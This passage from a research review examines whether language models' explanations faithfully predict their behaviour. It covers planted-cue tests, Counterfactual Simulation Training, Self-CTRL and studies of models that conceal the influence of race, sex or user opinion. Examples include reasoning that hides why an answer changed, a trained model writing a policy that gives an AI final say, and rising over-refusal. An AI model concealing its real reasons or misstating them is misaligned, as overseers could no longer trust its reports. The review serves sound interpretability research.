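A model that imitates human explanations scored as well as one trained to explain its own answers, probably because people and models rely on similar words in these tasks. This result fits Siegel and colleagues' suspicion that explanations can match a model's real reasons by coincidence. They suggest testing problems with several plausible solutions to see whether a model reports the one it used.

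### Reconciling the two comparisons

Olmo 3's explanations became more predictive during post-training, but tuning made no consistent difference to whether explanations mentioned influential words. These results are compatible because mentioning the right factor isn't enough to make the model's next answer predictable. For example, post-training could lead to explanations that mention a patient's age and also include which answer it favoured and how strongly.

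Another possible explanation is that the pretrained models in the two studies had different amounts of help. Siegel and colleagues showed theirs ten examples of the required format, because pretrained models need such examples to produce coherent explanations. If the Olmo base models scored low because they misunderstood the task, worked examples might have removed much of the gap. Giving the Olmo checkpoints the same ten examples at every stage would show how much of the rise in scores remains.

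The released pairs also can't show which stage of training caused a change. A developer's "instruct" model may have been through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, and the comparison treats these stages as one step. A gain at one stage could cancel a loss at another, as the drop at Olmo's Instruct SFT stage suggests.

### Whether training teaches models to hide sensitive reasons

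Alignment training may make explanations misleading about how a model uses race, sex and similar attributes. People who rate replies would mark down an explanation that gave a person's race as a reason for predicting a low income. This could train the model to stop using race, or to keep using it without saying so.

Mayne and colleagues looked for signs of this in the explanations that misled all five predictors. For each feature, they compared the rate of such failures in pairs where the feature changed with the rate in pairs where it stayed the same:

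relative risk = failure rate when the feature changes ÷ failure rate when it doesn't

For example, if explanations misled every predictor in 9% of the pairs that differed in education and 6% of the other pairs, the relative risk for education would be 1.5. If explanations conceal a sensitive feature, its relative risk should be above 1.

On the income task, the relative risk was about 1.0 for race, sex and age, and 1.29 for occupation. For education, the paper gives about 1.4 in the main text and 1.60 in a chart and the appendix. In the self-driving car dilemmas, the relative risk was only about 1.1 for scenarios that involved a choice between people of different social status, such as doctors and criminals.

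On the breast cancer task, the highest relative risk was 1.83, for whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Few people would be embarrassed to mention this treatment, but it may be difficult to explain because it lowers the risk of recurrence, while doctors tend to give it to patients whose risk is higher.

This is fair evidence that explanations don't mislead more about race or sex than about other features, but weaker evidence that they never conceal the influence of race or sex. Two people in a pair differ in at most two features. A pair that differs in race can differ in only one other feature, whereas other pairs can differ in two features such as education and occupation, which are harder to explain. If changes of race did not make explanations misleading, the relative risk should therefore be somewhat below 1. A value of 1.0 suggests that explanations mislead roughly as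 often about race as about an average feature.

Rare concealment would also be hard to detect. If 7% of explanations mislead every predictor for other reasons, and a hidden effect of race raised that to 8%, the relative risk would be only 1.14. A model that seldom uses race could therefore omit it from the explanation every time it mattered and still have a relative risk close to 1. A better measure would be how often the explanation gave any warning of the change, counting only the pairs in which changing the race altered the answer.

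Individual cases show how difficult it is to recognise concealment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted different incomes for two female managers, and the difference could have been due to race or marital status. One explanation mentioned neither but discussed the woman's sex as a disadvantage, noting that women in 1994 earned roughly 72 to 76 cents for every dollar men earned in comparable jobs. The model evidently did not avoid mentioning all sensitive features.

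In one of the car dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between two outcomes that would each kill five people. It wrote that its choice was arbitrary and that choosing by gender would be discrimination. Mayne and colleagues say that testing such a claim would require asking the model the same question repeatedly to see whether its choices vary.

Explanations seem to be less helpful on questions about social stereotypes. Mayne and colleagues used the Bias Benchmark for QA, which has questions such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, against about 35% for both on the main tasks. The lower scores might reflect concealment, but the test differed from the main tasks in more than its subject, because a language model wrote the second question in each pair.

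None of these measurements compares a model before and after alignment training, so even clear evidence of concealment wouldn't show at which stage the model learned it. It might come from pretraining. Chen and colleagues point out that language models learn to imitate people explaining human decisions, and people don't always admit to their prejudices. Calculating the relative risk for race and sex at each Olmo 3 checkpoint would be a more direct test. If preference training teaches concealment, those figures should rise after DPO relative to those for education and occupation.

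## Experiments that train models to give predictive explanations

NSG rose during Olmo 3's post-training, but each stage changed too many things at once to show why. A more direct test is to train a model specifically to be predictable from its explanations, then compare it with the same model before that training. However, a predictor can improve either because the explanations got better or because the model's answers got simpler.

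### Two ways to become predictable

Suppose a model screens applicants for a flat. It approves 60 in every 100, and its explanation is always that it accepts reliable tenants. This doesn't help a predictor, who guesses "approve" every time and is right 60% of the time. Training then rewards the model whenever the predictor guesses correctly. These invented numbers show three ways it could earn the same reward:

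| What the model does | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0% |
| Approves 95 in 100 and explains itself as before | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 0% |
| Decides as before, but states the income rule behind most decisions | 60% | 95% | 35 points | 88% |
| Switches to deciding mainly by income, and states that rule | 60% | 95% | 35 points | 88% |

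A model that approves nearly everyone is easy to predict, even though its explanations remain uninformative. Researchers can detect this by measuring how accurately the model's decisions can be predicted without its explanations. To tell whether the model has reported its old rule or adopted a new one, they have to compare its decisions before and after training, because the gain in accuracy is 35 points in both cases. People may want a model to follow the rules it states, but changing its decisions to fit a simple rule may also make them worse.

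### An early attempt with Llama 2

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, trained Llama 2 13B to imitate answers that agreed with earlier explanations. Given a question and an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly", GPT-4 wrote related questions, such as whether penguins can fly. Claude 2 then answered them in line with the explanation, even when the explanation was wrong.

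Average simulation precision rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. Task accuracy also rose by two or three points on average, though it fell by three or four points on three of the seven new datasets. When Llama 2 wrote its own training data, precision on one dataset rose by 4.4% in relative terms but accuracy fell by 5.4%, so the two stronger models probably contributed to the main result.

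Chen and colleagues didn't test a predictor without explanations, so simpler answers could account for some of the improvement. In one of their examples, the model was asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* came out after *Winter Soldier*. Its explanation gave the same two release dates before and after training, but the share of its answers to related questions that matched this explanation rose from 6% to 95%.

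### How Counterfactual Simulation Training works

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning that helps a predictor. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and three Qwen 3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The experimenters pair each question with a counterfactual. In some experiments, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the counterfactual is the same question without the cue. In others, a language model writes an ordinary related question, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most.
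2. The explained model reasons and answers both questions. With ordinary counterfactuals, it tries the original question 16 times.
3. Another language model acts as the predictor. It reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and guesses the answer to the counterfactual. It also makes a guess without the reasoning.
4. If none of the reasoning led to a correct guess, an untrained copy of the explained model rewrites it. The copy can see the model's answer to the counterfactual, and has ten attempts to write something from which the predictor guesses correctly.
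5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. Examples get extra weight if the reasoning turned a wrong guess into a right one, or the reverse.

All the questions had two options, and most experiments used 1,000 training questions and up to six rounds. For ordinary counterfactuals, Hase and Potts looked for questions where the predictor and the explained model disagreed about the correct answer. This made it harder for the predictor to succeed by answering from its own knowledge. They also trained the model on some of its existing answers to the counterfactuals, to keep those answers from changing.

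### Large gains on planted cues

With a planted cue, the predictor has to work out whether the cue changed the model's answer. The cues used in training changed gpt-oss-120b's answers 35% of the time on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. A predictor could therefore be right most of the time by always saying that the cue made no difference. Hase and Potts avoid rewarding this by using the G-mean:

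G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised as such)

On SNLI, a dataset about whether a statement follows from a description, training raised the share of influenced answers that the predictor detected from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%. Across four datasets, gpt-oss-120b's G-mean, which is 0 for a predictor that never detects any influence, rose by 31 to 48 points. (The paper's abstract calls a typical gain 35 "accuracy points", but these are points of G-mean.) Predictors that didn't see the reasoning did no better than before, so the improvement came from what the model wrote.

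In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed that it wasn't. Its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but justified the answer by calling the offence minor, without saying that the opinion had influenced the answer. After training, the model first argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view. From the new reasoning, a reader can correctly predict that the model would say she was wrong if the prompt left out the user's opinion.

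The trained model's wording closely follows the instructions for step 4, under which the copy must argue strongly for the answer the model gives without the cue, and then say that it is changing its answer because of the cue. If the cue made no difference, the copy must say so. The model has therefore learned a format that nearly states its answer to the counterfactual. Its explanations are still informative, because the low rate of false alarms shows that it doesn't claim to defer to the cue every time.

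But training may have changed how the model decides as well as what it reports. The reasoning comes before the answer, so a model that now works out its own view and then defers to the user may be deciding in a new way. Hase and Potts also found that the extra weight in step 5 can affect how often cues sway the model. The reasoning helps most when a cue has changed the answer, so giving those examples too much weight also teaches the model to follow cues. They chose a weight that kept the rate of influence roughly constant in the larger models.

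### Small gains on ordinary questions

On ordinary counterfactuals, Hase and Potts report that the predictor's accuracy rose by about 2 points, but only part of this is due to better reasoning. The simulatability gain rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on a set of ethical questions about whether a claim is justified. On another set of ethical questions and on legal questions, the predictor also improved when it wasn't shown the reasoning, and Hase and Potts attribute the improvements on these questions to the model's answers. On MMLU, the predictor's accuracy fell slightly both with and without the reasoning.

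Explanations therefore became more useful on only two of the five datasets, by 0.9 and 1.5 points. The results for the legal questions and the other ethical questions are closer to those of the flat-screening model that approves nearly everyone. The change in answers may be harmless, since a more consistent model is often better, but it isn't an improvement in how the model describes itself.

In one SNLI example, training led to an explanation that better predicted the model's behaviour. A man with a backpack is looking at white objects on the ground, and the question is whether it follows that he is hiking. The untrained model answered no, and its explanation was that he might be on a street. When the counterfactual placed him on a mountain trail, the predictor expected the answer to change, but it was still no. The trained model also answered no, but its explanation was that he could be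 standing, and the predictor correctly expected the answer to stay the same.

A planted cue is easier to deal with partly because the model can see what it needs to explain. Hase and Potts tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of their main model, by putting the cue in the counterfactual, so that the model had to describe in advance how it would respond. The model couldn't know which of six cues would appear, so it might explain how it would treat a leaked answer when the counterfactual cited a professor, which didn't help the predictor. Ordinary counterfactuals can change a question in many more ways. The rewriting in step 4 also worked less often for ordinary counterfactuals, at most 70% to 80% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for planted cues.

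### Comparison with prompting and plain reinforcement learning

A simpler approach than training is to ask the model for more predictive reasoning. Hase and Potts tried four prompts on Qwen 3 235B, using MMLU questions with planted cues. The best one told the model that someone would use its reasoning to predict its answer to a similar question. It raised G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 from training. The model can evidently report some of a cue's influence when asked. Instructions hardly alter how gpt-oss-120b reasons, so Hase and Potts varied its reasoning-effort setting instead, which made little difference.

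Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning alone, in which the model learns only from its own attempts. gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours with rewriting, but took more than ten hours without it. On cues absent from training, it scored 81% with rewriting and about 67% without. Rewriting made the reasoning more predictive without making it longer. The average length was 137 words before training, 133 after training with rewriting, and 187 after reinforcement learning alone.

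### What transferred and what did not

The gains on planted cues carried over to new cues and new subjects. After training on MMLU questions, gpt-oss-20b's G-mean rose by 28 to 47 points on science, ethical and medical questions. But training on cues didn't help with ordinary counterfactuals, nor did training on ordinary counterfactuals help with cues. Hase and Potts suggest that such training may need a wide variety of examples to cover the situations that matter.

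Training also worked less well on cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. It raised Qwen 3 235B's G-mean from 53% to only 57% on these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts call this a failure to generalise, but the problem is more basic, because they trained the model on the same discouraging cues that they tested. It learned the training questions perfectly but still did badly when the cues appeared in new questions.

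Training usually changed task accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. In a separate check, gpt-oss-120b was trained on science questions with planted cues and tested on harder science and engineering questions. Its accuracy was 90.2% before training and 90.1% after.

Hase and Potts don't appear to have tried a predictor that wasn't used in training. A model could learn phrases that help the training predictor but mean little to anyone else. This seems unlikely for planted cues, since any reader can understand a statement that the model is deferring to a professor. It's a more serious concern for the one- or two-point gains on ordinary questions.

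### Larger models benefit more from training

Before training, size made no clear difference to how well predictors detected the influence of cues. On MMLU questions with unfamiliar cues, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 235B both had a G-mean of 35%. After training, the 4B model scored 61% and the 235B model 70%. However, the 235B model didn't clearly beat the 30B one, which reported the influence of cues more often, both when they had mattered and when they hadn't.

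This is modest evidence that larger models learn more from such training. It comes from one model family, and the two smaller models were trained with a higher learning rate than the largest, so they changed more at each step. The starting scores don't contradict Mayne and colleagues' finding that NSG rises with size among the smaller Qwen 3 models. A larger model may be better at naming the symptoms that matter in a patient's record but no more likely to mention that it copied an answer from a professor.

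### Self-CTRL and the model's stated rules

*Self-CTRL* tests whether a model's general description of its behaviour matches what it does. The model states a rule in one conversation and responds to a specific request in another, and a scoring procedure measures how well the response matches the rule. Reinforcement learning can then change the rule to fit the behaviour (explanation training), the behaviour to fit the rule (behaviour training), or both.

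The first task used imaginary coins. Llama 3.1 8B learned to write sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. For 50 of the coins, it also learned to state that chance. Explanation training used 40 of the other 50 and rewarded the model for stating a chance that made its own flips likely. Another term in the training objective kept the flips from changing.

The researchers tested the model on the last ten coins. They compared its stated chances of heads with the share of heads in its flips, using R², which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for statements no better than giving the average for every coin. R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about the same as the 0.62 for a model trained on the true chances of the other 90 coins.

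This is the clearest case of an explanation improving while the behaviour stayed the same. A formula made the predictions, so the model couldn't have exploited a predictor's habits. But the model only had to report the chance of heads, a single number, which is much easier than reporting the reasons for a medical or moral judgement.

In the second task, Llama described in two or three sentences how it handles a category of requests, such as those involving personal information. Eight copies of Llama, each instructed to favour or reject a particular moral theory, judged whether Llama's responses followed the rule it had described. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took no part in the training, then predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. The accuracies with explanations in this table are calculated from the other two columns.

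| Version of the model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.0% | about 71% | −9% |
| After explanation training | 73.2% | about 95% | 81% |
| After behaviour training | 78.5% | about 72% | −29% |

Behaviour training made the model easier to predict for a predictor that didn't read its explanations, but predictors that read them did little better than before. The researchers suggest that the original rules were vague, so training the model to follow them mostly made it more cautious in ways that an outsider would expect anyway. Behaviour training also made the model safer. On HarmBench, a set of attempts to get harmful replies, the success rate fell from 15% to 0.5%, though refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Training both sides together gave an NSG of 66% and a HarmBench success rate of 3.5%. Accuracy on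 200 MMLU questions stayed within about two points in every version.

### Rules that predict without describing much

Some of the rules behind the high NSG of 81% after explanation training are odd. When asked how it handles requests about its identity or about human control over AI, the trained model gave the rule that it wouldn't explain how to hack credit card systems or describe methods of suicide. It then wrote a company policy that gave an AI assistant final say over which projects to pursue. All eight judges counted this as consistent with the rule, which doesn't cover AI control.

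A predictor could reasonably infer from such a rule that the model will comply with almost any borderline request. That may be most of the information the predictor needs, but it reveals little about how the model reasons about the subject. A useful check would be to tell the predictor only that the model usually complies and measure how much of the gain remains.

The same problem affects another result in *Self-CTRL*. Gemini wrote requests that the model would refuse according to its stated rule, and explanation training raised the share it actually refused from 36% to 92%. But the requests depended on the rule, so once the rule listed only extreme harms, Gemini wrote requests for things like the steps to engineer a highly lethal virus, which the model might well have refused before training too.

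The researchers knew that a model can be consistent in trivial ways, for example by refusing everything and saying so. Their models often drifted towards stating the principle "be safe", whatever the category. The researchers therefore asked for specific criteria and penalised unnecessary refusals when training behaviour. This worked less well on Qwen 3 8B, whose NSG barely improved. That model complied with nearly everything in the training data, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one. The results come from single training runs, so they don't show how much results vary between runs.

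### Training explanations can mislead stronger predictors

Karvonen and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested trained models' explanations on several outside predictors. They trained Qwen 3 8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on explanations from their automated investigations of unexpected behaviour. On new cases, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, so a test with only a weak predictor would have made the training look successful. The models had learned to make confident, specific claims about which changes to the prompt would alter their behaviour, and many of the claims were wrong.

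On questions with planted cues, the same training made the larger model better at saying whether a cue had influenced it, raising its accuracy from 59% to 68%, but did not help the 8B model. Karvonen and colleagues also argue that tests with planted cues can overstate progress, citing the contrast in Hase and Potts' study between 35 points on cues and 2 points on ordinary questions.

Training the two models on a narrower task worked better. They read a proposed edit to a prompt and predicted, yes or no, whether it would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially on new investigations, including ones with prompts from a different source, and on planted cues not seen in training.

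This improvement doesn't seem to depend on the models having special access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict both themselves and each other, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. The models could have learned about their own behaviour from examples of it, as an outsider would. If so, training should help most with the kinds of behaviour the examples cover, which would fit the failure of Counterfactual Simulation Training to transfer between planted cues and ordinary questions.

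## Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it, and longer reasoning

Training a model to explain itself can also change its answers, which makes the results hard to interpret. Another approach is to keep the model fixed and vary what the predictor reads. That could be chain-of-thought reasoning, a post-hoc explanation, a long reasoning trace or a list of the words that influenced the model.

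### Why reasoning might not reveal more

Chain-of-thought reasoning should be a better guide to a model's behaviour than an explanation written after the answer, if the answer depends on the reasoning. But the answer may already be fixed before the model writes any reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues inferred for many school science questions. In that case, the reasoning is a justification of the answer, just as a later explanation would be.

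Even when reasoning determines the answer, it may describe only one case. A model could list a patient's chest pain, high blood pressure and age, then answer that he has heart disease. A reader couldn't tell from this how the model would answer for a similar patient without chest pain. A single sentence after the answer, stating that the chest pain was decisive, would be more useful.

The model also reasons separately about each new case. Its answer about the second patient depends on reasoning that the predictor never sees. The predictor sees the reasoning about the first patient, but that reasoning affected only the first answer, which the predictor already knows.

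Chen and colleagues found that putting the explanation before or after the answer made little difference on StrategyQA, as did Hong and Roth. The distinction is also less clear in reasoning models. They produce a reasoning trace before the reply, so they may have worked out the answer before writing the explanation, even if the explanation comes first in the reply.

### Reasoning traces and explanations for the user

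Mayne and colleagues compared reasoning traces with explanations for the six Qwen 3 models, whose full traces are available. Three predictors (gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) read either the trace or the explanation in the reply. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. Both improved the predictions, but the explanations consistently gave a higher NSG.

Mayne and colleagues suggest two reasons. The prompt asked the models to name the important features only in the explanation, and the useful parts of a long trace may be hard to find. The first reason seems more important, since 722 words isn't much text for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash to read. A trace that discusses every feature of a patient's record may not show which features would change the diagnosis if they were different.

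The traces may still have been relevant to the answers despite this result. The model writes its explanation after the trace, so the explanation may be a good summary of it. Giving predictors both texts would show whether the trace contains anything useful that the explanation omits. Shortening the traces to 135 words would show how much of the difference is due to length.

A reasoning trace still seems to be better than no reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their search for unexpected behaviour with Qwen 3 8B's reasoning mode on, so that the predictor could read the trace as well as the reply. The predictor's AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.81 in their tests without reasoning. (AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to an edit that changes the behaviour than to one that doesn't.) But the new search also found different behaviours, which may have been easier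 to predict.

Some of the traces would mislead a reader or provide no warning. One prompt listed 14 television shows and asked for a short story about two of them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb* for this prompt, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. The choice depended mostly on the show's position in the list. The model chose it in 30 of 30 responses when it came first, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last.

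In another case, a user asked for an alternate-history timeline and described Woodrow Wilson as "the world's first fascist dictator". The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30 traces, it planned the geopolitics of the timeline without mentioning how it would portray him. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often traces omit or misstate a cause.

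### More reasoning effort

Many reasoning models have a setting for how much they reason before replying. Mayne and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at four levels of reasoning effort. Claude's explanations had a slightly but significantly higher NSG at high effort than with no reasoning. GPT-5.2 showed no clear trend.

They also swapped explanations between the two models. The table shows NSG at each level of effort.

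| Reasoning effort | Claude Sonnet 4.5, own explanations | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2's explanations | GPT-5.2, own explanations | GPT-5.2, Claude's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 30.5% | 31.6% | 22.7% |
| Low | 37.8% | 31.3% | 35.6% | 30.9% |
| Medium | 37.1% | 32.2% | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| High | 39.8% | 33.4% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

Claude's NSG rose by about 6 points from no reasoning to high effort. It also rose by about 3 points when the predictors read GPT-5.2's explanations instead of Claude's own. About half of Claude's gain must therefore have come from changes in its answers, unless GPT-5.2's explanations also improved with effort. With more reasoning, Claude's answers may have become easier to predict from any sensible account of the case. GPT-5.2's NSG rose by 4 points from no reasoning to low effort, then barely changed.

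The table also shows that a model's own explanations are more useful than another model's for some reason besides its access to its own reasoning trace. Without a trace, the advantage was still 3.4 points for Claude and 8.9 points for GPT-5.2, and it didn't grow steadily with effort. Each model must therefore have some other source of information about its own answers, which may be a tendency to use the same arguments each time.

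For eight proprietary models, Mayne and colleagues also checked whether longer reasoning traces were associated with more helpful explanations. They scored each explanation +1 if it corrected gpt-oss-20b's guess, −1 if it made a correct guess wrong, and 0 if it made no difference. The correlation between this score and trace length was negative for every model, but tiny, ranging from −0.018 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to −0.061 for GPT-5 mini. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation in the scores.

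This is poor evidence that long reasoning does harm. Models tend to reason longer about hard questions, and their answers to these may be harder to predict for other reasons. A single guess is also a very rough measure of an explanation's usefulness, so the true relationship could be stronger than these figures suggest. A better test would compare the shorter and longer traces a model produces when it answers the same question many times. Still, the results make it unlikely that simply letting a model reason longer will greatly improve its explanations. This fits Hase and Potts' result for gpt-oss-120b on planted cues.

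### Quoted sentences, single words and written reasoning

The form of the explanation made a much larger difference in Hong and Roth's reading-comprehension study. Three open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages didn't answer. In each of 1,204 pairs, the counterfactual was a second question about the same passage. GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to the second question.

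The models wrote chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations. Hong and Roth also used MExGen, which alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the model's answer, to find the most influential sentence and the most influential word within it. They put this evidence into fixed templates or had GPT-4o mini rewrite it more fluently. The table shows how many percentage points each form of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

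| What the predictor read | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 24.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 14.7 | 9.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Selected evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | 0.6 | −1.1 |

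Chain-of-thought beat post-hoc explanation by 16 to 21 points, though it wasn't much longer, averaging 31 to 36 words compared with 21 to 26. The two could also be very similar. For a question about who patented an engine in 1805, both contained little more than the fact that Arthur Woolf patented it that year.

The most influential word didn't help the predictor, which isn't surprising, since the word in this example was "Arthur". The other results are harder to explain. Adding the most influential word to the most influential sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama, even though the predictor still had the whole sentence.

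### A predictor without the passage

The predictor probably gained so much from chain-of-thought partly because it wasn't given the passage. Hong and Roth say the predictor receives the passage, but the prompts printed in their paper contain only the questions, the model's first answer and, in the second round, its explanation.

One of their examples also suggests that the passage was missing. The counterfactual question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed 1890, which would be an odd guess if it had read the passage. In its chain-of-thought for the original question, the model said that the passage didn't mention the Eastern office. Given this explanation, the predictor correctly guessed that the model would decline to answer.

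Any text that quotes the passage will be useful to a reader who doesn't have it, whether or not the text reveals how the model decides. This would explain why fluent rewriting lost most of the benefit. The original sentence about Woolf also mentions that he invented a method of reducing heating and cooling in 1804, but the rewritten version mentions only the 1805 patent, so it wouldn't help with a question about the earlier invention.

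It would also explain why the models' reasoning was nearly interchangeable. The predictor gained an average of 21.5 points from reading a model's own chain-of-thought and 19.6 from reading another model's. The model's own reasoning always helped more, but by as little as 0.4 points. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information particular to the model.

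The choice of sentence mattered. For Llama, the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points, while a random sentence from the passage raised it by only 4.5. MExGen may have found what the model relied on. Or the two questions may often have concerned the same part of the passage, since the question writers made the unanswerable questions resemble answerable ones.

A second experiment gives some idea of how much explanations still help when the passage is available. Hong and Roth trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to imitate the answers of each explained model. One version learned only from the answers, and another also learned to reproduce the explanations. Both then answered the counterfactual questions with access to the passage. Training on the influential sentences changed accuracy by only −1.0 to 0.2 points. Training on Llama's chain-of-thought raised accuracy by 15.3 points,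 compared with 0.5 for its post-hoc explanations. For Mistral, chain-of-thought added 3.3 points and post-hoc explanations added 4.3.

Chain-of-thought may therefore have a real advantage for some models, but learning from explanations in training differs from reading one to make a prediction. A simpler check would be to repeat the main experiment with the passage in the predictor's prompt.

The value of quoted sentences also depended on which model made the predictions. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the predictor, Llama's chain-of-thought still added 17.9 points, but the most influential sentence added only 3.9.

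### How much detail to highlight

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also found that single words are often too small a unit for an explanation. The doctoral thesis compares highlighting single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases in the input. When a model checks a claim against evidence, a pair of phrases might link "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County". Across two tasks and two models, pairs of phrases did best on most of the properties tested, which included simulatability. Single words did better on one test of faithfulness, which measured how far the model's confidence fell when the highlighted text was removed.

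This comparison didn't include explanations written by the models, so it can't show whether highlighting is a better guide than chain-of-thought. The thesis also contains a study in which people decided whether to accept a model's verdict on a factual claim. Some read an explanation of the verdict, others read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third group read neither. The two kinds of explanation were about equally useful. People relied more on the evidence than on the explanations, and 64% opened both available passages for every claim. Accepting a verdict is a different task from predicting a model's next answer, but people doing either may need the source material more than a better form of explanation.

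### Differences that matter beside model and task

Mayne and colleagues found that going from no reasoning to high effort raised NSG by 5 or 6 points, similar to the difference between Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 14B. Reasoning effort can therefore matter when choosing between models of similar quality, but its effect is far too small to make up for a weak model or a task on which explanations seldom help.

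The order of reasoning and answer matters even less on general-knowledge questions, where a gap of a point or two could easily be due to chance. The gap of 16 to 21 points in reading comprehension is as large as many differences between models and tasks, but it probably applies mainly to readers who can't see the document the model is using. They would do better to ask for the document.

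## How results differ between tasks

The choice of task can affect NSG more than the choice of model. In Mayne and colleagues' main experiment, average NSG across the 18 models was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving-car dilemmas. That 37-point gap is larger than the gap of about 25 points between the best and worst models. All tasks used the same explained models, predictors and scoring, but they also differed in difficulty and in the variety of their features, so Mayne and colleagues warn against drawing practical conclusions from the comparison.

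### Dilemmas about self-driving cars

The average of 6.0% includes several models whose explanations made predictions of their behaviour worse. On the dilemmas, all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models had an NSG below zero by more than the margin of error. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from −44.9% to −17.4%.

How far accuracy falls at an NSG of −30.4% depends on how accurate predictors were without explanations. The fall is about 12 percentage points if they were right 60% of the time, but only about 3 if they were right 90% of the time.

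These results also show that a model's average score may be a poor guide to its score on a particular task. Gemma 3 12B and 27B both do well overall, with NSGs of about 34% and 35%, but their explanations misled predictors on the dilemmas despite the models' size. They were the only models in the study that didn't write a reasoning trace, so a lack of reasoning may make explanations less predictive on dilemmas than on patient records. Running the larger Qwen 3 models on the dilemmas with reasoning switched off would test this.

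In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 changed their choice when men and women traded places, which shows how an explanation can mislead. Each group had two doctors, an executive and one other person. When the men were in the car and the women were crossing on a red signal, both models chose to continue into the barrier and kill the men.

Claude wrote that each option kills four people with equivalent professions, so it relied on the principle of not actively harming anyone. It added that the pedestrians' illegal crossing didn't justify killing them. GPT-5.2 wrote that swerving would create a new danger for people outside the car, and that pedestrians are owed special protection.

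In the second version, the women are in the car and the men are crossing. All of these reasons still apply, so a careful reader would predict that both models will continue into the barrier, but both chose to swerve. The rule "spare the women" would have predicted all four answers, but neither explanation mentions it. One pair of questions can't show that the models follow this rule, because a model that chose at random would give this pair of answers a quarter of the time.

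On the dilemmas, a model's own explanations also had little advantage over other models' explanations, so they conveyed little about what led that particular model to its choice. The advantage was 0.9 points of NSG, compared with 4.0 to 4.6 points on the heart disease, income and breast cancer tasks.

### Questions about social stereotypes

Matton and colleagues give a similar example about hiring, but they asked each version of the question 100 times, so the result is much less likely to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man with a compassionate personality and a 26-year-old woman with excellent problem-solving skills. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never sex,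 so anyone relying on them would have expected it to favour the 26-year-old again.

Most of their evidence on social bias comes from 30 questions adapted from the Bias Benchmark for QA. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say which man is generally incompetent or answer that this is undetermined.

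The table shows how much each detail affected the models' answers (0 means no effect) and how often their explanations implied that it mattered.

| Detail | GPT-3.5, effect | GPT-3.5, cited | GPT-4o, effect | GPT-4o, cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
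| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |

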